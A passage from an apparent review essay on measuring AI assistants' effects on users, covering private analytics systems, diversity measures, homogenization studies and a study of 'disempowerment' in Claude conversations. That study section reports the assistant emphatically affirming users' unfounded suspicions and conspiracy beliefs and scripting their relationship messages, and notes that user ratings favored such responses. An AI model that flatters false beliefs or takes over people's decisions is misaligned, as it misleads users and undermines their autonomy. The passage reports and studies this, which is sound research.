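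In the paper's test, the hybrid list matched 45% of topics, less than the public list alone (51%) or a list that a language model created from the private conversations (59%). The public and private datasets both contained general chatbot conversations, so there may have been few new topics for the hybrid method to find.

Google's newer system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), also combines discovery with a list of likely categories. Analysts write their questions in advance, and the system determines which features of a conversation to record, such as medical symptoms and suggested tests. It finds common categories in the data, then uses a language model to suggest others that the privacy threshold may have hidden. Finally, it publishes a table of artificial records with approximately the same statistics as the real ones.

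On WildChat, SHIP answered 63%, 53% and 59% of factual questions correctly at epsilons of 1, 5 and 10, while Urania answered 6% to 7%. Raising epsilon barely helped Urania, so the format of its descriptions was probably a bigger problem than the noise. Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for such questions and expected it to do better. They also warn that their answer key had the same three-level structure as SHIP's categories, which may have favored SHIP.

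SHIP still handles rare or complicated patterns poorly. A language model can fill gaps only with categories to which it assigns a high probability, so an unexpected category still has to pass the threshold. When Chen and colleagues tried to record the order of topics within each conversation, most of the longer sequences disappeared, even at an epsilon of 10, because each complete sequence was its own category and few conversations shared one. Records of how people's use changed over a year would have the same problem unless analysts reduced them to a few broad categories.

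### Analysis inside secure hardware

Differential privacy limits what a published report reveals, but the system still has to read the original conversations. A developer's staff could copy them or run a different analysis. Cheu and colleagues prevent this with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that encrypt their memory and can prove to outsiders which program is running.

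In this system, a phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Both the key service and the programs run in secure hardware. There, a small language model classifies each text, and only noisy counts come out. The key service also tracks the privacy budget. The operator can't reset that record without destroying the keys, so the system can enforce a limit on repeated reports.

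Google uses this system for its Recorder app on Pixel phones, analyzing transcripts from people who have turned on data sharing. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that analysts can ask the model any question, even one designed to single out a user, because the noise protects the counts. It describes the guarantee as an epsilon of 1 per user. Cheu and colleagues specify that the guarantee covers one upload, so it applies per user only if each person uploads once in the period. They plan to let the system group uploads by person and week.

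The system can't yet run an analysis like Urania's. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the system processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch using Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Speed and memory limits make models with more than 20 billion parameters difficult to run, and private clustering remains future work.

Even with secure hardware, an attacker may be able to infer data from a program's timing or pattern of memory use, and Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding such flaws. Their system adds a layer of encryption that lets the server add up numbers from many phones and decrypt only the noisy total, so individual data stay hidden even if the hardware's protections fail. But the server can't read a transcript this way, so each phone has to turn its own text into numbers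 first.

These protections would add less for an assistant that runs on the developer's servers. The developer needs the text of each conversation to produce a response, and analyzing it in secure hardware does not protect copies kept for other purposes.

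## Detecting whether users are becoming more alike

Systems such as Clio and Urania mostly publish lists of topics and how common each one is. These lists show when people start asking for different things, but people can become more alike without any topic growing or shrinking. Detecting that requires measuring how varied users' messages are, using the same method in every period. The measure must exclude the assistant's responses, because their variety mainly reflects how the developer trained the assistant.

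### Measuring variety

Topic entropy needs only p, the share of conversations on each topic:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, gives the effective number of topics. Ten equally common topics have an effective number of 10. If one of them accounts for 91% of conversations and the others 1% each, the effective number drops to about 1.6. Entropy treats all topics as equally different, so a shift from roses to tulips counts as much as a shift from roses to tax law.

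Average pairwise distance takes similarity into account. An analyst embeds every message, measures the distance between each pair and averages the distances, so the result depends on which messages the embedding model places close together. The same method can compare people instead of messages, so that someone who writes eighty messages counts only once. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe each author by how often that author uses certain words and constructions, then average the differences between authors.

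Qiu and colleagues designed a measure called lineage diversity, which uses a tree of concepts with broad topics near the top and specific ideas at the bottom. For any two concepts, they find the smallest branch that contains both. Their formula is equivalent to

lineage diversity = 1 − ln(average of T / S) / ln(T)

where T is the number of concepts in the tree and S is the number in that smallest branch. The average runs over random pairs of concepts that people mentioned.

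In a tree of 100 concepts, divided into ten topics of ten concepts each, T/S is 1 for two concepts from different topics, 10 for two different concepts from the same topic, and 100 when the same concept comes up twice. If people mention all 100 concepts equally often, these cases make up 90%, 9% and 1% of pairs. The average T/S is then 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, which gives a diversity of 0.78.

| What people mention, in equal shares | Effective number of topics | Lineage diversity |
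|---|---|---|
| All 100 concepts | 10 | 0.78 |
| One concept from each topic | 10 | 0.48 |
| All ten concepts in one topic | 1 | 0.36 |
| A single concept | 1 | 0 |

Topic entropy is the same in the first two rows, although people in the second row mention a tenth as many concepts. Lineage diversity falls when people drop whole topics or narrow their range within each topic. Its weakness is that exact repeats count heavily. In the first row, they are 1% of the pairs but account for more than a third of the average, so a batch of copied prompts can lower the score considerably.

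### Why cluster shares can stay flat

The variance of a set of embeddings is their average squared distance from the overall center. It always splits into two parts:

total variance = Σ w × ‖μ(cluster) − μ(all)‖² + Σ w × v

Here w is a cluster's share of the conversations, μ is a center, and v is the average squared distance between a cluster's texts and its own center. The first sum is the variance between clusters and the second is the variance within them.

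Suppose half of a sample asks for help with retirement speeches and half with Python errors, and each embedding is a single number. In January, the speech requests sit at −3 and 3 and the Python requests at 7 and 13. The cluster centers are 0 and 10, so the variance is 25 between clusters and 9 within them, or 34 in total. By December, people phrase their requests more alike, and the values are −1 and 1 for speeches and 9 and 11 for Python. The variance within clusters has dropped to 1 and the total to 26.

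Cluster shares would be identical in both months, at 50% speeches and 50% Python. Topic entropy wouldn't change either. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen texts would fall from 68 to 52, because it is always twice the total variance.

Clio already calculates the within-cluster variance multiplied by the number of conversations, which is the total that k-means tries to minimize. Publishing this total wouldn't be enough to show whether users are becoming more alike, because Clio embeds Claude's summaries of conversations. If thousands of users picked up the same phrases, the summaries of their requests might not change. An analyst would have to embed the users' own words and keep the clusters fixed between periods, since extra clusters can always lower the total.

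### Rare topics below the minimum size

A minimum cluster size can also hide the loss of rare topics. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 sampled conversations fall into 50 large clusters of 1,800 each, and the other 10,000 cover 200 rare topics, with 50 conversations each. With a minimum size of 100, the report contains only the 50 large clusters, each with 2% of the reported conversations.

A year later, half of the rare topics have disappeared, and the people who would have raised them ask about common topics instead. Each large cluster now has 1,900 conversations, which is still 2% of reported conversations. The published shares have not changed, although 100 of the 250 topics are gone.

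The effective number of topics falls from about 79 to 63 if the system calculates it before discarding the small clusters, but it is 50 in both years if calculated from the published clusters. The share of conversations left out of the report also falls, from 10% to 5%, but this share isn't a reliable sign that topics have become less varied. It would have stayed at 10% if the same 10,000 conversations had moved from 200 rare topics to 110.

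This change barely affects the average pairwise distance. If any two different topics are a distance of 1 apart, the average falls only from 0.984 to 0.982, because two random conversations rarely share a topic in either year. A developer that wants to detect both kinds of convergence should therefore publish both the average distance between users' texts within the same cluster and the effective number of topics, calculated before the minimum size is applied.

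Neither figure names a topic or quotes a user, and one conversation in 100,000 can hardly change either. Hicke and Tomlinson published only results that each covered more than 200 users. One number for a whole sample easily satisfies such a rule, though a list of rare topics would break it.

Both figures can still produce false trends. A larger sample turns up more rare topics, so the sample size has to stay the same as usage grows. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, which measured how many four-word phrases appeared in more than one paper per year, using 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. They first compared the same number of words each year, but papers had grown longer, so the number of papers in the comparison fell from 31 to 9. With fewer papers to share phrases, sharing seemed to decline.

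After they fixed this, the most widely shared phrases in the 2020 papers came from the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers they had sampled for that year but only 6% of the 2019 papers. The automated jobs in WildChat could distort a comparison of users' messages in the same way.

### The model behind the lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to find homogenization in real conversations. They were testing their lock-in hypothesis, the idea that an assistant and its users can reinforce each other's beliefs until the whole population is stuck on a false one. In their mathematical model, this happens when the number of people times the two trust weights, n × λ₁ × λ₂, exceeds 1.

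The threshold comes from how confidence passes from the users to the assistant and back. At each step, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement of the unknown quantity, so confidence based on real evidence grows steadily. The assistant adds up λ₁ times the confidence of each of the n people, and each person then adds λ₂ times the assistant's confidence to their own. The users' confidence therefore returns to them multiplied by n × λ₁ × λ₂.

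With 100 people and weights of 0.11, this factor is 1.21. After 50 trips around the loop, the original confidence has grown almost 14,000-fold, while the evidence from measurements has grown only in proportion to the number of steps. New measurements then have little effect, and the group's estimates stay close to where its early errors put them. With weights of 0.09, the factor is 0.81 and the original confidence fades.

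Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times at each of three values of the factor. At 0.9, the group approached the truth. At 1.0, it also approached the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, it settled on a false value in every run. A very large user base doesn't necessarily push the factor above 1, because people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people can influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

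Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for young people, opinions ended up bunched near one end of a 0-to-1 scale, around 0.1 or 0.9.

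This shows that the loop can work in words as well as in equations, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the loop affects people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and used the same model for all of them, so the simulated people probably reacted in similar ways.

People's writing could also converge without any loop. In one version of the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, each author ends up with a mixture of a preferred style and the assistant's style:

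final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

If everyone has the same λ, the assistant's style cancels out when two authors are compared, and the difference between them shrinks to (1 − λ) times its original size. A λ of 0.3 leaves 70% of the original difference, even if the assistant never learns from its users. Retraining the assistant on what people write changes the style everyone is drawn toward, but not the size of the differences between authors. In this model, a new version of the assistant would make people more alike only if it made them more willing to copy it.

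### The test on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, because most of these came from automated jobs.

A language model listed the concepts that each conversation mentioned or implied, about 5.4 million in total. The researchers arranged them in a tree according to their embeddings. Another model picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The main analysis used the lineage diversity of these value-laden concepts in users' messages.

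Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. For GPT-3.5, however, diversity across all concepts fell in the full dataset and rose only after the researchers removed templated messages. Users could choose between the two models, so part of the contrast may come from people using them for different kinds of work.

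The second question was whether the trend in diversity changed when the WildChat site switched to a new version of a model. The study covers three such switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Gradual developments, such as a slow shift in users' interests, should not cause an abrupt change in slope, so finding one suggests that something happened on that date.

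The trend in value-laden diversity turned downward at all three dates (p < .05 each time). Other measures of diversity mostly supported the first two results but not the last, for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. Two of those measures showed no clear change, and topic entropy showed a possible increase (p = .06).

A population can become less diverse because its members change or because different people join. To separate these causes, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each person's diversity varied with the number of version changes so far. They controlled for the date, the user's language, conversation length and several other factors. The main estimate, based on 181 users, was negative with p = .07. If version changes had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

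They repeated this analysis with five other combinations of measure and data. All five estimates were negative, and two were significant. But all six analyses draw on the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. After accounting for the date and the version changes, the main regression also showed no sign that people's messages narrowed the longer they had used the service (p = .98).

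### Whether the feedback loop caused the declines

Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell after new versions arrived. They call the evidence early-stage and warn that other changes over time can make a kink design give misleading results. They think randomized experiments, which developers could run on their own users, would be a better test.

Even if the new versions caused the declines, the loop may not be the reason, because a new version can change many things about a model. If it refused more political requests, or became much better at one popular task, users' messages would probably narrow even if the developer hadn't trained it on any new user data. The study assumes that OpenAI trained each version on more recent human data and that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. It doesn't measure what any version learned from users.

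The study also measures which subjects people raise rather than what they believe. Two users who argue opposite sides of abortion make the dataset look less diverse because they mention the same concept, while ten users with identical views make it look more diverse if each asks about a different issue. Lineage diversity could therefore stay the same while a population locks in a false belief, or fall during an election just because everyone is asking about it.

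A change in the mix of users is another possible explanation. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot, changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, largely because of new users. The per-user regression is the right way to address this problem, but its main result was inconclusive.

Heavy users are overrepresented in WildChat, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of self-selection bias. Its trends have also sometimes run opposite to Copilot's. The share of conversations involving complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% in Copilot over six months of 2024, but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat between March 2023 and August 2024. A decline in diversity on WildChat may therefore not extend to people who use a mainstream assistant.

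The study provides some evidence that users' messages became less varied after version changes, but little evidence about why. The same analysis on a developer's own records, with reliable accounts and a much larger number of frequent users, could at least settle whether individual users' messages became less varied.

### Picking up the assistant's words

Chat records can also show whether users copy an assistant's wording. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) used WildChat to measure how much more likely a speaker was to use a word just after the other party had used it. For a set of common nouns in English conversations, the increase was about 14 percentage points for users and 44 points for ChatGPT. In conversations between two people, it was 10 to 13 points.

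People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to one another. That could still make a population more alike, because people usually adapt to many different partners and these users all adapted to the same one. But ChatGPT adapted to each user far more than the user adapted to it, so they were not all talking to quite the same partner. The effect didn't consistently grow over a conversation. Blevins measured only responses to the previous message, so the results don't show whether anyone kept using the words afterward.

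Hicke and Tomlinson cite research on WildChat that found users settle into a way of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations. If so, a study that begins with established users would miss most of the change. A person's messages can also become more consistent over time without becoming more like other people's, so an analyst has to measure the two separately.

### Convergence in finished work

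Researchers can look beyond chat records by comparing work from before and after assistants became common. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analyzed 61,565 programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so a change in similarity probably doesn't come from people switching topics.

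Programs have become more alike in their choice of random seed, a starting number that many programs include to make their results repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favored 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT's release, the share of programs with a seed that used 42 was growing by 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterward, it grew 0.9 points a month faster, and by May 2026 it had reached 91.9%.

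Burtch then measured the average distance between programs in the same contest, first by comparing the literal text of the code and then by comparing embeddings that reflect what the code is meant to do. After ChatGPT's release, the distance in text began to shrink by 0.0017 per month, which adds up to about 0.07 by May 2026, from a starting level of 0.78. The distance in meaning did not change significantly. The text converged mostly in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, while the choice of machine-learning methods stayed varied.

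This pattern also appeared among contestants who had been active before ChatGPT, so the arrival of newcomers can't fully explain it. Burtch's explanation is that people tell an assistant which method they want and leave the rest to it, so the rest comes out the same for everyone.

The finding that ideas did not converge is less certain. The plausible range for the monthly change in diversity of meaning runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so it could still have declined as steeply as diversity of text. Programs were also more alike in meaning in contests with more signs of AI-written code, although the association was only about half as strong as for text. A second measure, of how many independent directions the programs varied in, showed no decline in diversity of meaning. Kaggle also differs from most office work in rewarding people for finding a better approach than their rivals.

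Evidence from prose is more mixed. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used nearly 780,000 texts to track how much writing complexity varied within each of three sources: Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. This variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, though in the abstracts it was already falling and then fell faster. Growth in AI-written text predicted later declines on Reddit and in the abstracts but not in the news. The Reddit prediction is fragile because the test looked back 20 months in a series of only 83.

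Sourati and colleagues also had three language models polish 2,000 older texts from Reddit and the abstracts. The rewritten versions varied less in complexity, but their embeddings stayed very close to those of the originals. They conclude that the models kept the core content and made the style more uniform.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that editing can change the content too. For 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, they compared the students' own revisions with edits by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' edits were larger and moved the essays in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars. In the edited version, America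 wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently, which is a more hopeful conclusion.

These two findings are compatible, because changing a sentence's conclusion can leave most of its words, and therefore its embedding, nearly the same. Every measure of variety would also miss a uniform shift. If an assistant moved all 86 essays the same distance in the same direction, the distances between them wouldn't change. An analyst therefore has to track the average position of people's writing as well as its spread.

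In a separate experiment with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays by those who relied heavily on an assistant were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers assigned access to the assistant at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Some of the difference may therefore come from existing differences between the people who chose to rely on it heavily and those who didn't.

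Kosch and colleagues found little lasting convergence in the conference papers they studied. Vocabulary within each paper became more varied, by about 19% on one measure, between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. That doesn't rule out homogenization, since every author could be using the same richer vocabulary. They tested this more directly by counting shared phrases. From 2009 to 2020, about 0.39% of four-word phrases appeared in more than one sampled paper. That share rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT was released and disappeared when its use should have been highest.

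Some words rose and fell even faster. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept rising. A developer that tracked a fixed list of telltale words could easily mistake a change in which words were fashionable for the end of homogenization.

### What chat records leave out

Chat records begin when an assistant launches, so they can't be compared with an earlier period. Kosch and colleagues had four decades of papers, which let them see that conference prose was already becoming denser before language models arrived. Without the older papers, the whole increase might have looked like an effect of AI.

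Chat records also don't show what users do with a draft after the conversation. If an assistant suggests a river metaphor to a thousand speakers, its developer can count the suggestions but can't tell how many speakers cut the metaphor. Burtch's programs and the conference papers reflect any such edits, because they are the versions people chose to submit.

People who never use an assistant appear only in outside text. They are a natural comparison group, but they may be changing too. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) points out that people tend to match the tone and language of those they communicate with, so reading AI-written messages may be enough to influence someone. Kosch and colleagues cite research that found words typical of ChatGPT becoming more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts.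 If nonusers pick up the same habits, comparing them with users will make the effect of assistants look smaller than it is.

Each developer also has records of only its own assistant. If Claude users and ChatGPT users each remained as varied as before but the two groups grew more alike, neither company could detect the change from its own data. A collection of published essays, however, would include writing from both groups.

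*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 247 people wrote short essays with no assistant, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both models in different roles. The average similarity between writers' ideas was 0.735 without an assistant, 0.748 with one (p = .033) and 0.737 with both. People who use several assistants may therefore converge less than any one company would estimate from its own records. However, the difference between using one assistant and using two was not statistically significant (p = .065), and the different roles may have mattered more than the second model.

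Published text also has a serious gap, because it rarely shows who used an assistant. Sourati and colleagues relied on software that guesses whether a text is AI-written, and Burtch trained a classifier on the comments in people's code. Such tools make mistakes, and they can't identify someone who wrote every word alone after months of reading an assistant's drafts. Matching people's conversations to their published work would fill the gap but also reveal who they are, so such a study would need volunteers who agreed to share both.

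## Detecting influence that builds up over many conversations

Cumulative influence changes each person over time, so a measure of variety across people can miss it. Thousands of users could gradually stop writing difficult messages without help, and their messages could still vary as much as before. Sharma and colleagues made the first large-scale attempt to find harmful influence on users in real conversations. They couldn't link conversations from the same person, so they measured the disempowerment potential of each conversation separately.

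### Potential and actual harm

Their definition of disempowerment covers inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that aren't truly a person's own, and actions that conflict with the person's values. The study looked for conversations that could cause any of these. In Tom's case, they might look like this:

- Reality distortion potential: Claude confirms Tom's suspicion that Ruth is hiding debts, although nothing he has pasted in supports it.
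- Value judgment distortion potential: Tom asks whether he is a bad brother, and Claude gives a verdict instead of helping him decide what he owes her.
- Action distortion potential: Claude decides how Tom should answer Ruth and writes the message, which he sends unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes the patient's understanding of the illness, but whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses that power.

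Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. The paper's example is someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Tom's case is less clear, because writing to his sister may be part of how he works out what he wants to tell her.

The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it in daily life, and user vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation. This brought the total to seven questions, each answered on a scale from none to severe.

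The analysis had four stages. First, Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on all seven questions and checked moderate and severe cases for signs of actual harm. Next, it described what happened in the conversations. Finally, the researchers clustered these descriptions with Clio's method, and a model summarized each cluster.

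In the test described earlier, Opus 4.5's ratings usually matched a human's, although action distortion potential was among the harder questions. The researchers tested the checks for actual harm much less, adjusting the prompts until the results matched their own judgment on a handful of real examples.

### Rates in December 2025

The main sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from consumer Claude.ai accounts between December 12 and 19, 2025. Haiku 4.5 forwarded about 7% of them. The paper gives only a range for the rate of severe action distortion potential, but BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts it at one conversation in 6,000.

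| Pattern | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) |
| Severe action distortion potential | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

In the cases of actual reality distortion, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude supported, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most expressed no regret. The cases of actual action distortion mainly involved people who regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Some felt the message didn't sound like them. The researchers found no actual value judgment distortion in this sample.

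The researchers think the true rates of harm are probably higher than the measured rates, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to mention it. The measured rates could also be too high, because even a few false flags can noticeably inflate the rate of a pattern this rare.

Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many people use Claude for coding, and it would rise if many programmers moved to another tool, even if nothing changed for anyone else.

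In the cases of reality distortion potential, Claude more often agreed emphatically with a belief the user proposed than invented false information, which it rarely did. The user then built on the belief, and most of these conversations escalated. For action distortion, Claude most commonly wrote a complete script for the user to follow, usually about a personal relationship. These conversations mostly stayed at the same level, and users came back for instructions at each new decision.

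### A rise among rated conversations

To look for a trend, the researchers sampled 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these longer than others. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by the end.

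Signs of actual reality distortion rose to about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, then fell part of the way back. The peak was about 20 times the rate in the December sample of ordinary conversations, but Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because people may be more likely to rate conversations that went especially well or badly.

A change in subject matter explains at most part of the rise in disempowerment potential. The six riskiest subjects made up a growing share of rated conversations while software's share fell, but disempowerment potential also increased within those six subjects.

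The people giving ratings may have changed too. As Claude got better at coding, fewer programmers may have had a reason to complain, so personal conversations may have made up a larger share of the sample. The share of positive ratings did rise, from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. If nothing else had changed, this shift could have raised the share of flagged conversations by at most 15%, even if every flagged conversation had a thumbs-up. But this calculation doesn't account for any change in the mix of people giving a thumbs-up.

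Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. That would raise measured vulnerability even if their lives were no harder than before.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest increase. However, the rates rose over several months instead of jumping at the release, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models alone explain the increase. They think several causes probably contributed. The trend is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that Claude's influence on any particular person grew.

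### What users approved of

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the rated conversations. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, and Sharma and colleagues saw consistent patterns across subjects. It was also higher for conversations with signs of actual reality distortion, which suggests that people often don't notice when they have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average for conversations with signs of actual value judgment or action distortion, in which users often expressed regret.

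Flagged conversations may have higher approval partly because they were more common after June 2025, when ratings were higher overall. Positive ratings averaged about 78% before then and 83% afterward. If flagged conversations were twice as common in the later period, their approval would be about 0.9 percentage points above the overall average, even if users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

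Sharma and colleagues also found that the riskiest topics tended to be more popular in months when their rates of disempowerment potential were higher. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health, and about as strong but negative for software. This is weak evidence of what users prefer, because any two measures that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

Training may not reward such conversations even if users like them, so the researchers tested a reward model, or preference model, that had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering response, such as a request to confirm a suspicion. The researchers kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw such a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering.

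One test used best-of-N sampling, which takes N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result. If it scored disempowering responses lower than others, their share of the chosen responses would fall as N increased, and if it scored them higher, their share would rise. In the test, their share stayed about the same.

Training with this reward model would therefore be unlikely to make the problem much worse on prompts like these, but wouldn't reliably fix it either. Training directly on users' ratings might be riskier, since users tended to rate such conversations more favorably.

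One of the paper's examples shows why these responses are hard to penalize. A tired user who hadn't eaten by the afternoon, with a report due at five, asked the assistant to "just decide for me." One response told the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes, and scored 0.838. Another gave much the same advice but left the choice to the user, and scored −0.139. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a rater would prefer the first response 73% of the time.

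Many people would reasonably share that preference. Sharma and colleagues also caution that their grader sometimes rated two responses with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best." Being told to eat lunch is harmless once but could be a sign of serious dependence if the same person asks every day, and the reward model can't tell these cases apart.

### One long conversation or eighty short ones

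The study's classifiers rated each conversation without access to any others, so they could not detect influence that builds up across conversations. This affects the severity ratings because the scale depends partly on repetition. Action distortion potential is rated moderate when someone regularly hands over significant decisions, and severe when the person hands over many decisions in different areas of life. The classifiers could recognize such a habit only if it showed up within one conversation. The published descriptions of severe cases often mention dozens or hundreds of exchanges.

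If Tom had asked for all eighty messages to Ruth in one conversation, Opus 4.5 might well have rated it moderate or severe. But he started a new conversation each time, so Opus 4.5 would probably rate each one mild or lower.

The measured rates therefore depend on how people organize their chats. If a developer allowed longer conversations and more users kept everything in one chat, the measured rate of severe cases could rise without anyone becoming more dependent. A feature that encouraged people to start new chats could hide a real increase.

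### How newcomers can hide a rise

Unlinked conversations can also make a trend appear to go in the wrong direction. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, each with 100 conversations a month, and 2% of those conversations show reliance on the assistant. Six months later, the rate among these users has risen to 4%. Meanwhile, 300 new users have joined, and only 1% of their conversations show reliance.

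| Users | First month | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 existing users | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) |
| 300 newcomers | None yet | 300 of 30,000 (1%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 700 of 40,000 (1.75%) |

An analyst with an unlinked sample would report that reliance had fallen from 2% to 1.75%. The analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the rate among existing users fell to 1% and the rate among newcomers was 3%, the pooled rate would rise to 2.5%.

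Grouping users by sign-up date, as Chatterji and colleagues did for ChatGPT, would fix this example but doesn't help when people leave. Suppose half of the original 100 users show reliance in 1% of conversations and the other half in 3%. If the first half quits, the group's rate rises from 2% to 3% even though no user's rate has changed.

Comparing heavy users with light users is no substitute for following the same people over time either. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot, people who were active on many days wrote more complex messages and brought more complex tasks than occasional users, but they already behaved differently in their early conversations, so practice alone doesn't explain the gap. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

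### Following heavy users of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined linked conversations with a survey and a randomized trial. For the conversation analysis, the team ran 25 classifiers on more than three million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or the assistant using a pet name.

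To find heavy users, OpenAI recorded who was among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any given day, then followed those people for the rest of the study. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Most classifiers rarely or never activated for the majority of these users. But they activated regularly for the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people, a pattern that an average across all users would almost completely hide.

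For each user and each classifier, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily results:

share of conversations with the cue on day t = a + b × t

The slope, b, measures how fast the cue becomes more or less common for that person. The analysis covered users with at least 14 days of activity. Most slopes were flat or slightly negative, but a small group of users showed increasing emotional use.

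Chance could produce some of these increases. Someone who has one conversation a day for 14 days, each with a 20% chance of containing a cue, would typically show an apparent change of about 34 percentage points, up or down. Heavy users' slopes are less noisy because they have more conversations, but among thousands of people, some will still show steep increases by chance. Researchers can check for this by shuffling each person's days into a random order and fitting the lines again. If just as many people then show steep increases, the original increases aren't evidence of change.

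The way people entered the study could also hide real increases. They joined on a day of unusually heavy use, so their use was likely to fall afterward. Someone who was already dependent by then might also show no further change. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting people after they had become heavy users may have biased the results. They also couldn't tell whether increases came from ChatGPT or from events in people's lives.

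The survey received 4,076 replies, and for about 400 heavy users the researchers could compare their answers with their conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend also tended to trigger the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers measure something real, although people chose whether to answer the survey.

### Counting people instead of messages

A developer can learn something from linking conversations for just one week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates for both weekly users and messages.

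| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
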